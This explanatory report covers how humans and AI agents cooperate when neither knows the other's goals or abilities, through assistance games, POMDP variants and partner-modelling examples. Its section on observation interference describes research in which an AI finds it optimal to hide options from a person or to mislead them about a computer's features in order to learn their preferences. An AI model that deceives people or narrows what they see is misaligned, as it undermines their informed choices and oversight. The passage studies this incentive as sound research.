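# Optimal cooperation between humans and AI agents under uncertainty

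## Two partners who do not know each other's goals or abilities

A person and an AI agent cooperate when they work toward a shared goal and the result depends on what both of them do. An AI agent is a program that chooses and carries out actions on its own, such as writing and running code, booking a trip or steering a robot. Often the two start work before either knows what the other wants, believes or can do. Research on optimal cooperation under uncertainty concerns how well such a pair can do despite this, and how much each partner has to work out about the other. It draws on game theory, cognitive science and machine learning.

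*Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of an online shop throughout. The shop's checkout keeps timing out, and the owner asks a coding agent to "add a retry module" so that customers can pay. The shop's logs show that a timed-out payment has usually gone through and only the confirmation got lost, so an agent that does exactly as told will charge customers twice. The owner never wrote down that each order must produce exactly one charge, so the agent does not know this. The owner, in turn, does not know whether the agent will read the logs before it writes the code, and so cannot tell how much to spell out.

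### Four unknowns

The AI does not know the person's goal, skill, or beliefs, and the person does not know the AI's goals or abilities. These gaps in knowledge cause different failures, and a remedy for one can be useless for another.

An agent can misread a person's goal, meaning the outcome the person wants. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical user who gives an agent the destination, preferred airlines and meeting times for a business trip. The agent takes it for a holiday and books scenic flights with several layovers, a luxury resort far from the meeting venue, and guided tours. One question would have prevented this, but agents seldom ask. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 working sessions between open-source developers and coding agents. In the sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's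 coding agent, the agent stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns, while developers pushed back on its work after about 46% of their prompts. Misread goals don't explain all of this pushback, because the count includes bug reports. The developers were also early adopters who had agreed to have their sessions logged, so they may not be typical.

Asking helps less when the person is mistaken. The shop owner believes that a timed-out payment has failed and would tell the agent so if asked, but the logs contain evidence against this. Liu and colleagues found that in 100 real exchanges, 56% of first instructions left out requirements that later proved necessary. Of the useful requirements that users added afterwards, 52% could have been inferred from the project.

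They then built 64 software and research tasks in which a simulated user knows only part of what the job requires, and the project's files and behaviour reveal the rest. Eight frontier models completed between 61% and 83% of the tasks when the instruction listed every requirement. When it contained only what the user knew, they completed between 3% and 28% at the first attempt. In ten of 100 audited failures, the agent's main fault was building the user's false belief into the work although the project's records contradicted it.

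The owner's skill also matters, because an agent that overrates it may hand over a repair that the owner cannot check. Researchers have studied this side of the problem rather little. Of the 50 works that the review *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) covers, only 10 model uncertainty about the human, mostly through coarse traits, self-reports or how much people rely on the AI.

A person can see what an AI agent does but not what it is trying to achieve. Bansal and colleagues describe a shopping agent that buys a seemingly overpriced part because it has found that the cheaper one will not fit. A buyer who does not know this may think the agent careless or worse, and may well cancel a sound order. (The agent in their example has also overlooked the buyer's budget, so each lacks information the other has.) Because people can misread an AI in this way, *On the Utility of Accounting for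 Human Beliefs about AI Intention* (2024) treats their beliefs about its intentions as something the AI should infer.

An AI's abilities are what it can do and how reliably it can do it. When Bansal and colleagues asked ChatGPT in 2024 to chart a data set of leaf measurements, it produced a chart from simulated data. A user who assumed that it had the real file would have mistaken invented numbers for measurements. People judge what an AI can do by generalising from what they have seen it do. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) gives the example of someone who sees a model answer college physics questions and expects it to manage elementary mathematics, but draws no conclusion about its knowledge of Japanese literature. If the model's real strengths do not follow that pattern, the person gives it unsuitable tasks. A model that outperforms another on every question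 can then be less useful, because people use it for questions it cannot answer. People with little experience of an AI may also find it harder to recognise when its judgments need scrutiny. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) connects this difficulty with the partners' need to establish common ground.

### Policies, rewards, beliefs and models

A policy is a rule for what a partner does in each situation. A reward is a number that measures how good an outcome is for the partners' goal. In an assistance game, for instance, the human and the AI share one reward, but only the human knows what it is. A belief is the set of probabilities that a partner assigns to things it cannot see, such as the other's goal.

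Beliefs change with evidence by Bayes' rule: multiply the old probability of each possibility by the probability of the evidence if that possibility were true, then rescale so that the results add up to 1. Go back to the trip, with made-up numbers. From the person's past travel the agent gives a 30% probability to a business trip and 70% to a holiday. The person now asks for a hotel near the convention centre. Suppose that 80% of business travellers would ask for this, and 10% of holidaymakers. Then

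P(business | request) = (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.24 / 0.31 ≈ 0.77.

One remark has raised the probability of a business trip from 30% to 77%. That change came entirely from the 80% and the 10%, which describe how each kind of traveller behaves. Together they form a small partner model, meaning whatever one partner uses to predict the other's actions. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017) describes such models as predicting properties of another agent, such as its actions, goals or beliefs.

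Theory of mind is narrower than partner modelling. In *Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind?*, Premack and Woodruff (1978) wrote that an individual has a theory of mind if he "imputes mental states to himself ...". In this report, the term means predicting or explaining behaviour by attributing goals, beliefs and intentions. A table of how often a customer cancels flights is a partner model, but it involves no theory of mind because it attributes no mental states to the customer.

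The last term is best response, which is the policy that does best given the partner's policy. Suppose a plan that fits the trip earns 10 points and any other plan earns 0. An agent that ignores the hotel request does best by always planning a holiday, which earns 7 points on average. The best response to this person's habits is to plan a business trip after the request and a holiday without it. This policy is right for the 24% of trips that are business trips with the request and the 63% that are holidays without it, so the average rises to 8.7 points.

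### What "optimal" means

The AI can score at most 8.7 while the person's habits stay fixed, but the pair can do better if the person changes too. Suppose the person can add a sentence stating the purpose of the trip, which takes 1 point off the score for the time and attention involved. Adding it every time gives 10 − 1 = 9. Adding it only when the AI would otherwise guess wrong is better. That happens on business trips with no need for that hotel (6% of trips) and on holidays that call for it (7%). The average deduction then falls to 0.13 and the pair scores 9.87, the highest score any pair of policies can reach in this example.

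From here on, "optimal" refers to that figure, the highest expected reward the pair could reach given what each partner can observe. A pair that knew everything from the start would earn 10. The difference of 0.13 is due to what the partners don't know, so it would be unfair to blame either of them for it. A pair that earns 8.7, however, falls more than a point short of what it could have earned with the same information.

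The same ordering holds for teams that act over many steps. *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (2011) contains a proof of the chain

Q\* ≤ Q_BG ≤ Q_POMDP ≤ Q_MDP,

where Q stands for the expected reward of taking a given joint action now and continuing well afterwards. Q\* is the true optimum for partners who each see only their own observations. Q_BG is the value if they could pool their observations one step late, Q_POMDP if they could pool them at once and for free, and Q_MDP if they could see the whole situation. So the cost of ignorance has at least two sources. Some of it comes from knowledge that one partner has and the other lacks, and free communication would remove it. The rest comes from things that neither can see, such as a strike that nobody has announced, and no amount of talking between the two will help with those.

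### The claim, and the case against it

Çelikok, Peltola and colleagues (2019) wrote in *Interactive AI with a Theory of Mind* that when humans and AI systems work together, "both need to form a model of the other." Such models help on the trip, where earning 9.87 requires the person to predict what the agent will conclude from a hotel request, and the agent to know how different travellers ask for hotels. The plain rule "always state the purpose" requires neither and still earns 9, so it could easily do better if models of the partner take a lot of effort to build or are often wrong.

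David Hume argued in 1740 that people can coordinate only if they all know what behaviour to expect from one another, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge*. The entry credits David Lewis with the first explicit analysis of common knowledge, in 1969. Roughly, something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that the others know it, and so on. Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque brought the idea into computer science around 1990 with their theory of joint intentions. Tambe (1997), in *Towards Flexible Teamwork*, built a version of the theory into working agents. In that version, a team jointly intends an action if its members are committed to completing it together and mutually believe that they are doing it, which typically obliges each member to tell the others how the task stands. Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *The Communicative Multiagent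 Team Decision Problem*, then compared two versions of the theory with the communication policy that earns a team the most reward. This changed the question from what teammates should believe to how much reward their communication earns. More recent agents learn to cooperate by trial and error, without a built-in theory of teamwork.

Two partners can fail to cooperate because one does not know what the other prefers. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which two researchers, Row and Column, each choose between problems C and D. Row is happy to work on either problem with Column, and gets 1 if they match, 0 if alone on D and −0.1 if alone on C. Column does better with C whatever Row does. If Row knows this, both choose C and get 1 each. If Row thinks Column is equally likely to pick either, Row's expected payoff is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.1)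 = 0.45 from C and 0.5 from D. Row then picks D while Column picks C, and they get 0 and 0.5 respectively. An accurate model of Column's preferences would have led Row to choose C, as would an honest message from Column, who has every reason to send one.

There is less evidence from people. Çelikok and colleagues had ten participants play a version of Twenty Questions, in which the AI had to find a target word by asking whether other words were relevant to it. One AI treated the answers as fixed facts about relevance. The other assumed that the player had a model of the AI and chose answers to steer it. Participants did noticeably better with the second AI, and the difference was statistically significant after 12 questions. But the sample was very small, and the study varied only the AI's model, so it addresses only half of the claim. For the two-sided version, *Bi-Directional Mental Model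 Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (2025) cites earlier findings that teams perform better the more closely their members' mental models of the task match. This is a correlation, and it may arise partly because working well together brings those models closer.

The opposing view is that something simpler can replace these models, such as a convention (like driving on the right), communication, or training. *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues, 2026) compared communication with prediction. A robot and a simulated human, each controlled by its own language model, did 1,000 household tasks such as moving plates to the kitchen. Seeing what the partner was doing reduced wasted effort, and sharing what they knew about the objects shortened the work by up to 25%. Making each language model predict its partner's next action before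 choosing its own lowered the success rate in 15 of 16 comparisons.

This is evidence against the view that more modelling is always better. It is weaker evidence that good predictions would be useless, because many of the predictions were bad. Two of the four language models named the wrong type of action more than half the time, even with complete knowledge of the house. The experiments also had no human participants.

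Training can give an agent a model of its partner even when nobody builds one in by hand. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) trained agents to play a cooking game with other programs, rewarding them only for the soup the team produced. The partners differed in how fast they could prepare ingredients and serve, and the agent could decide which of these two jobs its partner did. The agent was not designed to track these speeds, but after training, the researchers could recover them from its internal memory with a simple linear decoder. The decoder worked much less well when the agent had trained without the ability to assign jobs.

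Part of the dispute is about words. *When Researchers Say Mental Model/Theory of Mind of AI* (2025) takes the opposing view that effective collaboration does not require the AI to have a theory of mind, only systems that support mutual adaptation and understanding. But the same paper describes AI systems as building statistical models that predict human behaviour, which are partner models in the sense used here. Dafoe and colleagues go further and count any behaviour that has adapted to the partner as understanding, even if no explicit prediction occurs. On this broad reading the claim is close to trivial, since any policy that suits a partner contains an implicit prediction.

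A useful test compares two pairs of partners with the same information. In one pair, each partner models the other's goals, beliefs or abilities and updates that model as they work. In the other, both partners rely on fixed conventions, plain messages or habits from training. The claim is that the modelling pair achieves a higher reward, even after accounting for the resources modelling uses, and that both partners must model each other to gain this advantage. The opposing view is that the pair without such models does as well or better.

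## Formal models of a team in which knowledge is divided

To compare two pairs of partners fairly, we need to state exactly what each partner knows. Several mathematical models let us do this. They differ in which kinds of ignorance they can express and in how much computation it takes to find the best plan. In general, models that allow more ignorance are harder to solve.

### Separate observations, one shared reward

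A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) describes one decision-maker who acts over time without seeing the full state of the world. A decentralised POMDP extends this to a team of two or more. At each step, every partner receives its own observation and chooses an action. The state and the partners' joint action determine the probability of each next state, the team's reward, and what each partner is likely to observe next. All partners share the reward, but each partner's policy can depend only on its own observations so far. In the online shop, the agent might see the payment logs while the owner sees the customers' complaints.

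This model can represent anything that only one partner knows, such as a goal or a skill, as a feature of the state that only that partner observes. But the number of possible policies is very large. Suppose two partners each have two actions and receive one of two observations at every step. Over ten steps, a partner can face 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 different histories of observations, and its policy must name an action for each. Each partner therefore has 2^1023 possible policies, and the pair has 2^2046, or about 10^616.

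Clever algorithms can skip most of these, but the worst cases remain hard. Bernstein, Givan and colleagues (2002), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that the problem is NEXP-complete even for two partners, provided the task has fewer steps than the world has states. NEXP is the class of problems that a computer could solve in exponential time if it always guessed right. It follows that no algorithm can solve every decentralised POMDP in polynomial time. If NEXP is larger than the class of problems solvable in exponential time, as most complexity theorists believe, the worst cases take longer than exponential time. An ordinary POMDP of this kind is PSPACE-complete, which means that a polynomial amount of memory is enough to solve it, though the time may still be exponential.

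Their proof turns a puzzle about tiling a huge board into a problem of teamwork. Each partner receives a random square, which the other does not see, and must name a tile for it. The pair can be sure of avoiding a penalty only if both answer from the same tiling of the whole board, in which all neighbouring tiles fit. Finding the joint plan is therefore as hard as tiling the board, because each partner's action has to fit whatever the other may have seen.

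In *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, Goldman and Zilberstein identified classes of team problems that range in complexity from NEXP, the worst case, down to P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. They studied, for example, teams in which one partner's actions do not affect what happens to the other.

Even when solving a decentralised POMDP is computationally feasible, the solution is hard to apply in practice because it specifies a policy for both the human and the AI, and a designer can install a policy only in the AI.

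### A goal that only the person knows

The assistance game is a decentralised POMDP with a much simpler division of knowledge. Both partners see the state of the world and each other's actions, and the AI lacks only one thing, the person's goal. The game, as Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, define it, has these components:

- a set of world states, and probabilities for how each joint action changes the state;
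- a set of actions for the human (H) and one for the AI (R, for "robot");
- a set Θ of possible goals, of which only the human sees the true one, θ;
- a reward r(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state, both actions and the goal, and which both partners receive;
- a probability for each combination of starting state and goal;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

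A human policy π_H and an AI policy π_R together have an expected joint return

J(π_H, π_R) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …],

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at each step. An optimal pair of policies makes J as large as possible. In the example of the business trip, where γ is 1, the maximum of J is 9.87.

The idea comes from two papers that treat the person differently. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, modeled the person as part of the environment. The person follows a fixed policy that depends on a hidden goal, and the AI watches and chooses helpful actions. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, modeled the person as a second player who also plans. Only the second model gives the person a reason to teach the AI, for example by choosing an action because it is informative.

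If the human policy is fixed, the AI faces an ordinary POMDP in which the goal is the hidden part of the state and the person's actions are evidence about it. Laidlaw and colleagues call this an assistance POMDP. Its solution is the AI's best response to that policy. In the trip example, it earns 8.7. Choosing the best action is still hard. Fern and colleagues proved that it is PSPACE-complete even when every action has a deterministic effect.

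Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the full game, with a person who plans, also reduces to a POMDP. The reduction uses an imaginary coordinator who sees everything that both partners see but does not know the goal. At each step the coordinator gives the AI an action and gives the human a rule, such as "prepare bread if you want a sandwich and tomatoes if you want soup". The human applies the rule to the true goal, and the coordinator learns about the goal from the resulting action. The coordinator is a single decision-maker, so this is a POMDP, with one hidden state for each combination of world state and goal. The AI can therefore act optimally if it remembers only the current state and its belief about the goal, not the history of the game.

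With |A_H| human actions and |Θ| goals, the coordinator can choose among |A_H|^|Θ| rules for the human, and it can pair each rule with any of the AI's |A_R| actions. For example, suppose two cooks each prepare one of three ingredients or wait at each step. If there are six possible recipes, the coordinator has 4⁶ × 4 = 16,384 options at every step.

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to avoid searching through the rules. Their algorithm plans backwards from the end of the task, so at each step it already has the AI's planned response to every human action. Since the human knows the goal, the algorithm can work out the human's best action for each goal and discard the rest. For an AI plan that starts with action a_R, the value of a state s (which here includes the goal) is

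V(s) = r(s) + γ max_{a_H} Σ_{s′} T(s, a_H, a_R, s′) V_{a_H}(s′),

where T is the probability of reaching s′, and V_{a_H} is the value of the AI's planned continuation after the human does a_H. The search now covers only the AI's own actions, 4 instead of 16,384, and still finds the optimum.

In a kitchen with two ingredients and three recipes, this cut the computing time from 395 seconds to 0.11. With four recipes, the older method ran out of memory, while the new one took 0.16 seconds. The new method can also handle people who make mistakes, by replacing the maximum with a probability for each human action. That probability may depend on how good the action is.

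These kitchens are tiny, and larger games are still hard to solve. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) describes exact solutions as intractable for an AI that has to plan while it works, except in special cases such as tasks where a single human action can reveal the goal. Laidlaw and colleagues use an approximate method in a building game with more than 10^400 possible goals.

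### The half that the assistance game leaves out

In a standard assistance game, only the AI lacks information. The person knows the goal, the state of the world and what the AI's actions do. In an optimal pair of policies, the person also knows how the AI will respond, because the two policies are computed together. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that their optimal pair is the best the human and AI can achieve "if they can coordinate perfectly" before the human learns the goal. They set aside what happens when several pairs are equally good and the partners pick different ones. The game therefore cannot represent a shop owner who wrongly thinks that a timed-out payment has failed, or who does not know whether the agent will read the logs.

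*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) gives both partners private observations. The human still knows the goal but may see only part of the world, and the AI may see things that the human does not. This makes the problem NEXP-hard again. If the partners share all their private information, the problem becomes an ordinary POMDP.

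They then asked whether an AI that shares the person's goal would ever have reason to limit what the person sees. By their definition, an action interferes with observations if another action would have the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but give the person a more informative view. One view is more informative than another if someone could produce the second from the first by deleting or scrambling parts of it, without knowing anything else about the world.

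In the main example from Emmons and colleagues, a person wants to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on graphics processors, and asks for a list of available versions. The AI knows which versions are compatible with the machine's other software, but the person does not. The AI cannot send messages, but it can remove versions from the list. Suppose one of the four available versions works. With the full list, the person picks the right one a quarter of the time. If the AI hides the other three, the person always succeeds. Emmons and colleagues proved that in some games like this one, every optimal pair of policies includes such interference with what the person sees.

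This seems to contradict a classic theorem that free information never makes a single decision-maker worse off. The explanation is that someone who knows the AI's policy can tell from the shortened list which versions work, even though the list reveals less about which ones exist. When Emmons and colleagues compared whole policies in this way, they found that an optimal pair without interference always exists.

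For single actions, the incentive disappears if the AI has no private information, because it then has nothing to convey by hiding things. It also disappears if the AI can send the person messages without limit or penalty. In either case, some optimal pair involves no interference. Real messages take time to read and people can misunderstand them, so Emmons and colleagues expect the incentive to matter even where the AI can write to the person.

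The AI may also interfere in order to learn what the person wants. Suppose someone is choosing between two computers for a job, both built around ordinary processors, and the AI wants to know, for later jobs, whether this person prefers graphics processors. It can make one of the two look like a machine with graphics processors and watch which one the person picks. The AI therefore has a reason to mislead someone who simply picks the more attractive option. It has no such reason if the person plays optimally, for instance by using the choice between the two similar machines as a code for the other preference, but people would not naturally do this. Free messages in both directions make both the deception and the code unnecessary.

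Human error can give the AI an incentive to interfere that these conditions do not remove. Suppose one of two command options is better by either 1 point or 7, with equal probability. A manual gives the exact difference, while a summary identifies only the better option, leaving an expected difference of 4. If the person picks each option with probability proportional to e raised to its expected value, a common model of noisy choice, they earn 3.93 points on average with the summary and 3.86 with the manual. Emmons and colleagues proved that for any level of noise in this model, there is a game in which the AI must interfere even though neither partner has private information.

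The paper's numbers arise because people in the model make more mistakes when less is at stake, and the summary hides the cases where little is at stake. The suggested explanation, that a long manual is easier to misread, does not account for them. The experiments used only simulated people, so they do not show whether real people behave this way.

In the CUDA example, the AI needs a model of the person because it has to predict that they will install something from the list. The person can take the list at face value and needs no model of the AI unless they also want accurate beliefs about which versions exist. Even then, well-calibrated probabilities for the policies that the AI might follow are enough.

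### Not knowing how the partner will act

A person who has only probabilities for the AI's policy can no longer rely on a jointly chosen plan. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) starts from this situation and presents the interactive POMDP, which models it from one agent's point of view. The hidden state includes the physical world and a model of the partner, which can cover the partner's preferences, abilities and beliefs, including beliefs about the first agent. The two agents need not share a reward.

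In their main example, two agents face a pair of doors, with a prize worth 10 behind one and a tiger that carries a penalty of 100 behind the other. Listening has a penalty of 1 and identifies the tiger's door 85% of the time. With one move left, an agent should open a door only if it is more than 90% sure where the tiger is. Hearing the tiger growl twice from the same side makes the agent 97% sure. But if its partner opened a door between the two growls, the first growl is no longer useful, because the tiger moves at random after a door is opened.

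An agent can hear a door creak when its partner opens it, but it sometimes hears a creak when no door has moved. The agent should judge the sound by what its partner believes. A sensible partner that has not yet heard any growls has no reason to open a door, so the creak was almost certainly a false alarm.

An agent's beliefs about its partner's beliefs can be nested infinitely, and in that case no algorithm computes the optimal plan exactly. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi therefore limit the nesting to a finite number of levels. At level 0, an agent treats its partner as random noise. At level 1, it has beliefs about level-0 partners, at level 2 about partners up to level 1, and so on. If an agent considers M models at each level, planning at level l requires solving on the order of M^l POMDPs, or about 1,000 for ten models and three levels. In *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive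 POMDPs*, Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz later reduced the computation by tracking a sample of beliefs at each level, but this does not reduce the number of possible policies.

An agent of this kind finds a best response to its beliefs about its partner. It may fail to predict a partner who reasons at a higher level, and two such agents are not guaranteed to reach the best joint plan.

Ad hoc teamwork, meaning cooperation with a new partner without prior agreement, often allows a simpler model. A common approach is to assume that the partner is one of a limited number of types, each with its own policy, and to treat the type as a hidden variable. In the cooking game of Mon-Williams and colleagues, for example, the type is the partner's speed at each job.

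In the shop, the type could be whether the owner can check code. Suppose the agent thinks that 40% of owners can check code, and this owner responds to a repair by asking about a particular line. If 50% of owners who can check code would ask such a question, and 5% of those who can't, the probability that this owner can check code rises from 40% to (0.4 × 0.5) / (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.05) ≈ 87%. The agent might then send a shorter explanation with its next repair.

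If each type has a fixed policy, this is again a POMDP, with the same form as the assistance POMDP but with an ability in place of the goal. When there are few types, it takes much less computation than nested beliefs. But a real partner may fit none of the types, or may change in response to the AI, and the agent can then become confident in the wrong type.

### When a person has no single reward function

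An assistance game requires a reward function, and a person may not have one. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, bases this objection on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's argument that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. A reward function ranks any two outcomes by giving each a number. If Berlin was right, no such ranking fully captures what a person values, and the θ that an AI tries to infer does not exist.

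Suppose the shop owner cannot rank a strict fraud check, which stops more stolen cards, against a loose one, which spares honest customers from handing over personal data. The owner may give different answers on different days. An AI that assumes the owner has a reward function will probably treat the differing answers as noise around two nearly equal values, and expect a small improvement to either option to make the owner prefer it. But an owner who cannot compare the two may be just as undecided after the improvement.

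Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) argue in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that such reversals make a person look irrational to the AI. An AI that takes a person to be irrational can have less reason to leave decisions to them. To solve this, the paper keeps the assistance game but drops completeness, the assumption that a person can rank any two options.

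Spizzirri objects that incomplete rankings only postpone the problem, since the AI must eventually choose one action. It can weigh the values against each other after all, choose arbitrarily, or leave each decision to the person, which is impractical when there are many decisions. But leaving them to the person seems reasonable when a person and an AI work together and such conflicts are rare. Spizzirri also accepts that a fixed specification is often adequate for bounded tasks under outside supervision, which would include booking a trip or repairing a checkout.

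When a person's preferences are incomplete, there may be several joint plans, none better than the others. A pair's distance from the optimum is therefore well defined only where the person can rank the outcomes.

### Which model covers which unknown

The table matches the unknowns listed at the beginning to the models that can represent them. An interactive POMDP or a model with partner types can describe either the human's or the AI agent's uncertainty, depending on whose point of view is modeled.

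| What a partner does not know | Models that can represent it | Where it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The person's goal | All of them; in assistance games it is the parameter θ | Nowhere |
| The person's beliefs and skill | Decentralised POMDP and partially observable assistance game, through what only the person observes; interactive POMDP, including mistaken beliefs; ad hoc teamwork, with skill as the type | Standard assistance game, where the person sees the whole state and the AI knows what the person can do |
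| The AI's goals | Interactive POMDP from the person's side; ad hoc teamwork, if types differ in their goals | Decentralised POMDP and both assistance games, where the AI shares the person's reward by definition |
| The AI's abilities | Interactive POMDP or ad hoc teamwork from the person's side; decentralised POMDP and partially observable assistance game, if only the AI observes what it can do | Standard assistance game, where the person knows what the AI can do |

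## Why the best joint plan needs each side to model the other

In an assistance game, the AI learns about the person's goal by watching the person act. How much it learns depends on why it thinks the person acted that way. A small constructed example shows how much this can matter.

### Red or blue

A person and an AI are buying balloons for a party. The person picks up one pack in a shop, and the AI then orders a second pack online. The person's goal is "red only" with probability 0.2 or "either colour" with probability 0.8. The AI knows these probabilities but not the goal, and the two cannot exchange messages.

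The shop's red and blue balloons are equally good, so a person who wants "either colour" has no reason to prefer one. Online, the blue ones are better. The AI's order earns the pair these rewards:

| Goal | AI orders red | AI orders blue |
|---|---|---|
| Red only | 1 | 0 |
| Either colour | 0.4 | 1 |

The person's own pack always suits the goal, so the score leaves it out.

A literal person shops as if alone, picking red if they want only red and tossing a coin if either colour will do. A pedagogic person also considers what the AI will infer from their choice, so they pick blue if either colour will do, because someone who wanted only red would not pick blue. A literal AI assumes the person is literal, and a pragmatic AI assumes the person is pedagogic.

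Suppose the person picks red. The literal AI's belief in "red only" becomes

P(red only | red) = (0.2 × 1) / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.2 / 0.6 = 1/3.

Ordering red would then earn 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 0.4 = 0.60 on average, and ordering blue would earn 2/3 × 1 = 0.67, so the literal AI orders blue. If the person picks blue, the AI knows that the goal is "either colour" and also orders blue. It therefore orders blue whatever the person does.

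The pragmatic AI takes a red pack to mean "red only" and a blue pack to mean "either colour", so it orders the colour that the person picked. The four pairs earn:

- **Literal person, literal AI:** the AI always orders blue, for 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.80.
- **Pedagogic person, literal AI:** the person's choice now reveals the goal, but the AI still orders blue, for 0.80.
- **Literal person, pragmatic AI:** half of those who want "either colour" happen to pick red, and the AI orders red for them too. The pair earns 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.76.
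- **Pedagogic person, pragmatic AI:** the AI's order is always right, for 1.00.

If both partners start out literal, neither can gain by changing alone. The person's change makes no difference, and the AI's change loses 0.04. If both change, they gain 0.20.

This result depends on the numbers. The literal AI would order red if its belief in "red only" were above 0.375, where the two orders are equally good. If the initial probability of "red only" were 0.25 instead of 0.2, a red pack would raise that belief to 0.4. The literal AI would then order red after a red pack and blue after a blue pack, and a pedagogic person could earn 1.00 with it. So it is sometimes enough for one side to model the other.

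A pair could also earn 1.00 without any modelling if they had agreed beforehand that the AI would copy the person's colour. The two models here lead both partners to that rule when they have had no chance to agree on it.

### A ceiling on what a literal AI can infer

Lazarski and Fisac proved that the literal AI's difficulty in this example is a general one. Suppose that the person's true goal has k equally good first actions, and that all of these are also among the m best first actions for another goal. If the AI initially gives the true goal probability b, then after seeing one of these actions from a perfectly rational person who acts as if alone, its belief is

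m·b / (m·b + k·(1 − b)).

With k = 1 and m = 2, this is 2b/(1 + b). In the balloon example, b = 0.2, which gives the 1/3 found above.

This limit holds however rational the person is. A more rational person makes fewer mistakes, so the AI can more confidently rule out any goal for which the observed action would have been a mistake. But picking red is not a mistake for someone who wants "either colour", so red is still only twice as likely under one goal as under the other. If two goals have exactly the same best actions, the AI learns nothing about which one is true.

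Lazarski and Fisac illustrate this with a building task, in which a person and a robot take turns to build one of two shapes from four blocks. Once two blocks are stacked, one shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, while the other needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Each correct block earns 1 point and each wrong one loses 1.

Suppose the person wants both blocks at the side, but the robot gives this shape a probability below 1/3. If the person places a block at the side, the robot's belief in this shape rises but stays below 1/2, so it puts the last block on top. If the person places a block on top, that block is already wrong. Either way, the person cannot get the shape they want. Lazarski and Fisac call such a robot incorrigible in the short term.

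### Four models, each built on the one before

Their remedy is for the robot to reason through a sequence of models of the person (H) and the robot (R):

- **H0** pursues the goal as if alone.
- **R1** assumes that the person is H0, updates its belief by Bayes' rule, and tends to choose the better action but sometimes errs.
- **H2** predicts how R1 will respond to each possible action, and chooses with that in mind.
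- **R3** assumes that the person is H2 and does whatever is best given that assumption.

H0 corresponds to the literal person, R1 to the literal AI, H2 to the pedagogic person, and R3 to the pragmatic AI. Only R3 acts in the real world, because the other three are steps in its reasoning.

R1's errors let H2 tell the two actions apart. Suppose b = 0.2 and R1 chooses each action with probability proportional to e raised to that action's expected reward. After a block at the side, R1 assigns probability 1/3 to the two-at-the-side shape and places its own block at the side 34% of the time. After a block on top, R1 knows the goal is the other shape and mistakenly adds a second block on top only 12% of the time.

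A person who wants one block at the side and one on top therefore does better by starting on top, which earns 2 × 0.88 = 1.76 points on average, against 2 × 0.66 = 1.32 for starting at the side. A person who wants both at the side earns 0.68 by starting there and −0.24 by starting on top. H2 has a different best first move for each goal, so R3 can be certain of the goal after seeing one move.

If R1 never erred, H2 would have no preference about which block came first, because R1 would always complete the mixed shape and never the other one. The balloon example has the same tie, because a literal AI that always orders blue gives the person no reason to prefer either colour. The calculation above assumed that a pedagogic person prefers the more informative pack.

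When the chance of error is small, one action has only a small advantage. If R1 weighs rewards ten times as heavily, the advantage of starting on top falls from 0.44 points to about 0.0025. Lazarski and Fisac show that when b is below 1/3, the person's assumed rationality has to grow exponentially with R1's reliability for the signal to stay clear. Real people are unlikely to act on such tiny differences. They may still arrive at the same code, because a block at the side looks like the natural sign for a shape that needs two of them. Lazarski and Fisac call this code a focal point, the economist Thomas Schelling's term for a solution that people settle on because it stands out.

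Lazarski and Fisac proved that H2 and R3 are an optimal pair for the whole task, in the limit where both are fully rational, if two conditions hold. First, each goal must have its own best actions for H2, with no overlap between goals, so that one move reveals the goal. Second, after that move the team must still be able to earn as much reward as if the AI had known the goal from the start. No pair can do better than one in which the AI already knows the goal, and under these conditions H2 and R3 do equally well.

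Checking the conditions takes time proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions available to each partner, which is far less than solving the general game takes. The balloon example meets both conditions if the modelled AI makes occasional errors. But a single action cannot distinguish between more goals than the person has actions to choose from, so many real tasks will fail the first condition.

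Lazarski and Fisac calculated the robot's belief in the building task across many starting probabilities and degrees of human rationality. The literal robot's belief levelled off at the ceiling, while the pragmatic robot's approached certainty. Even from a starting probability of 1%, the pragmatic robot became nearly certain if the modelled person was rational enough. These calculations used simulated people, so they don't show whether a real person would place blocks as R3 predicts.

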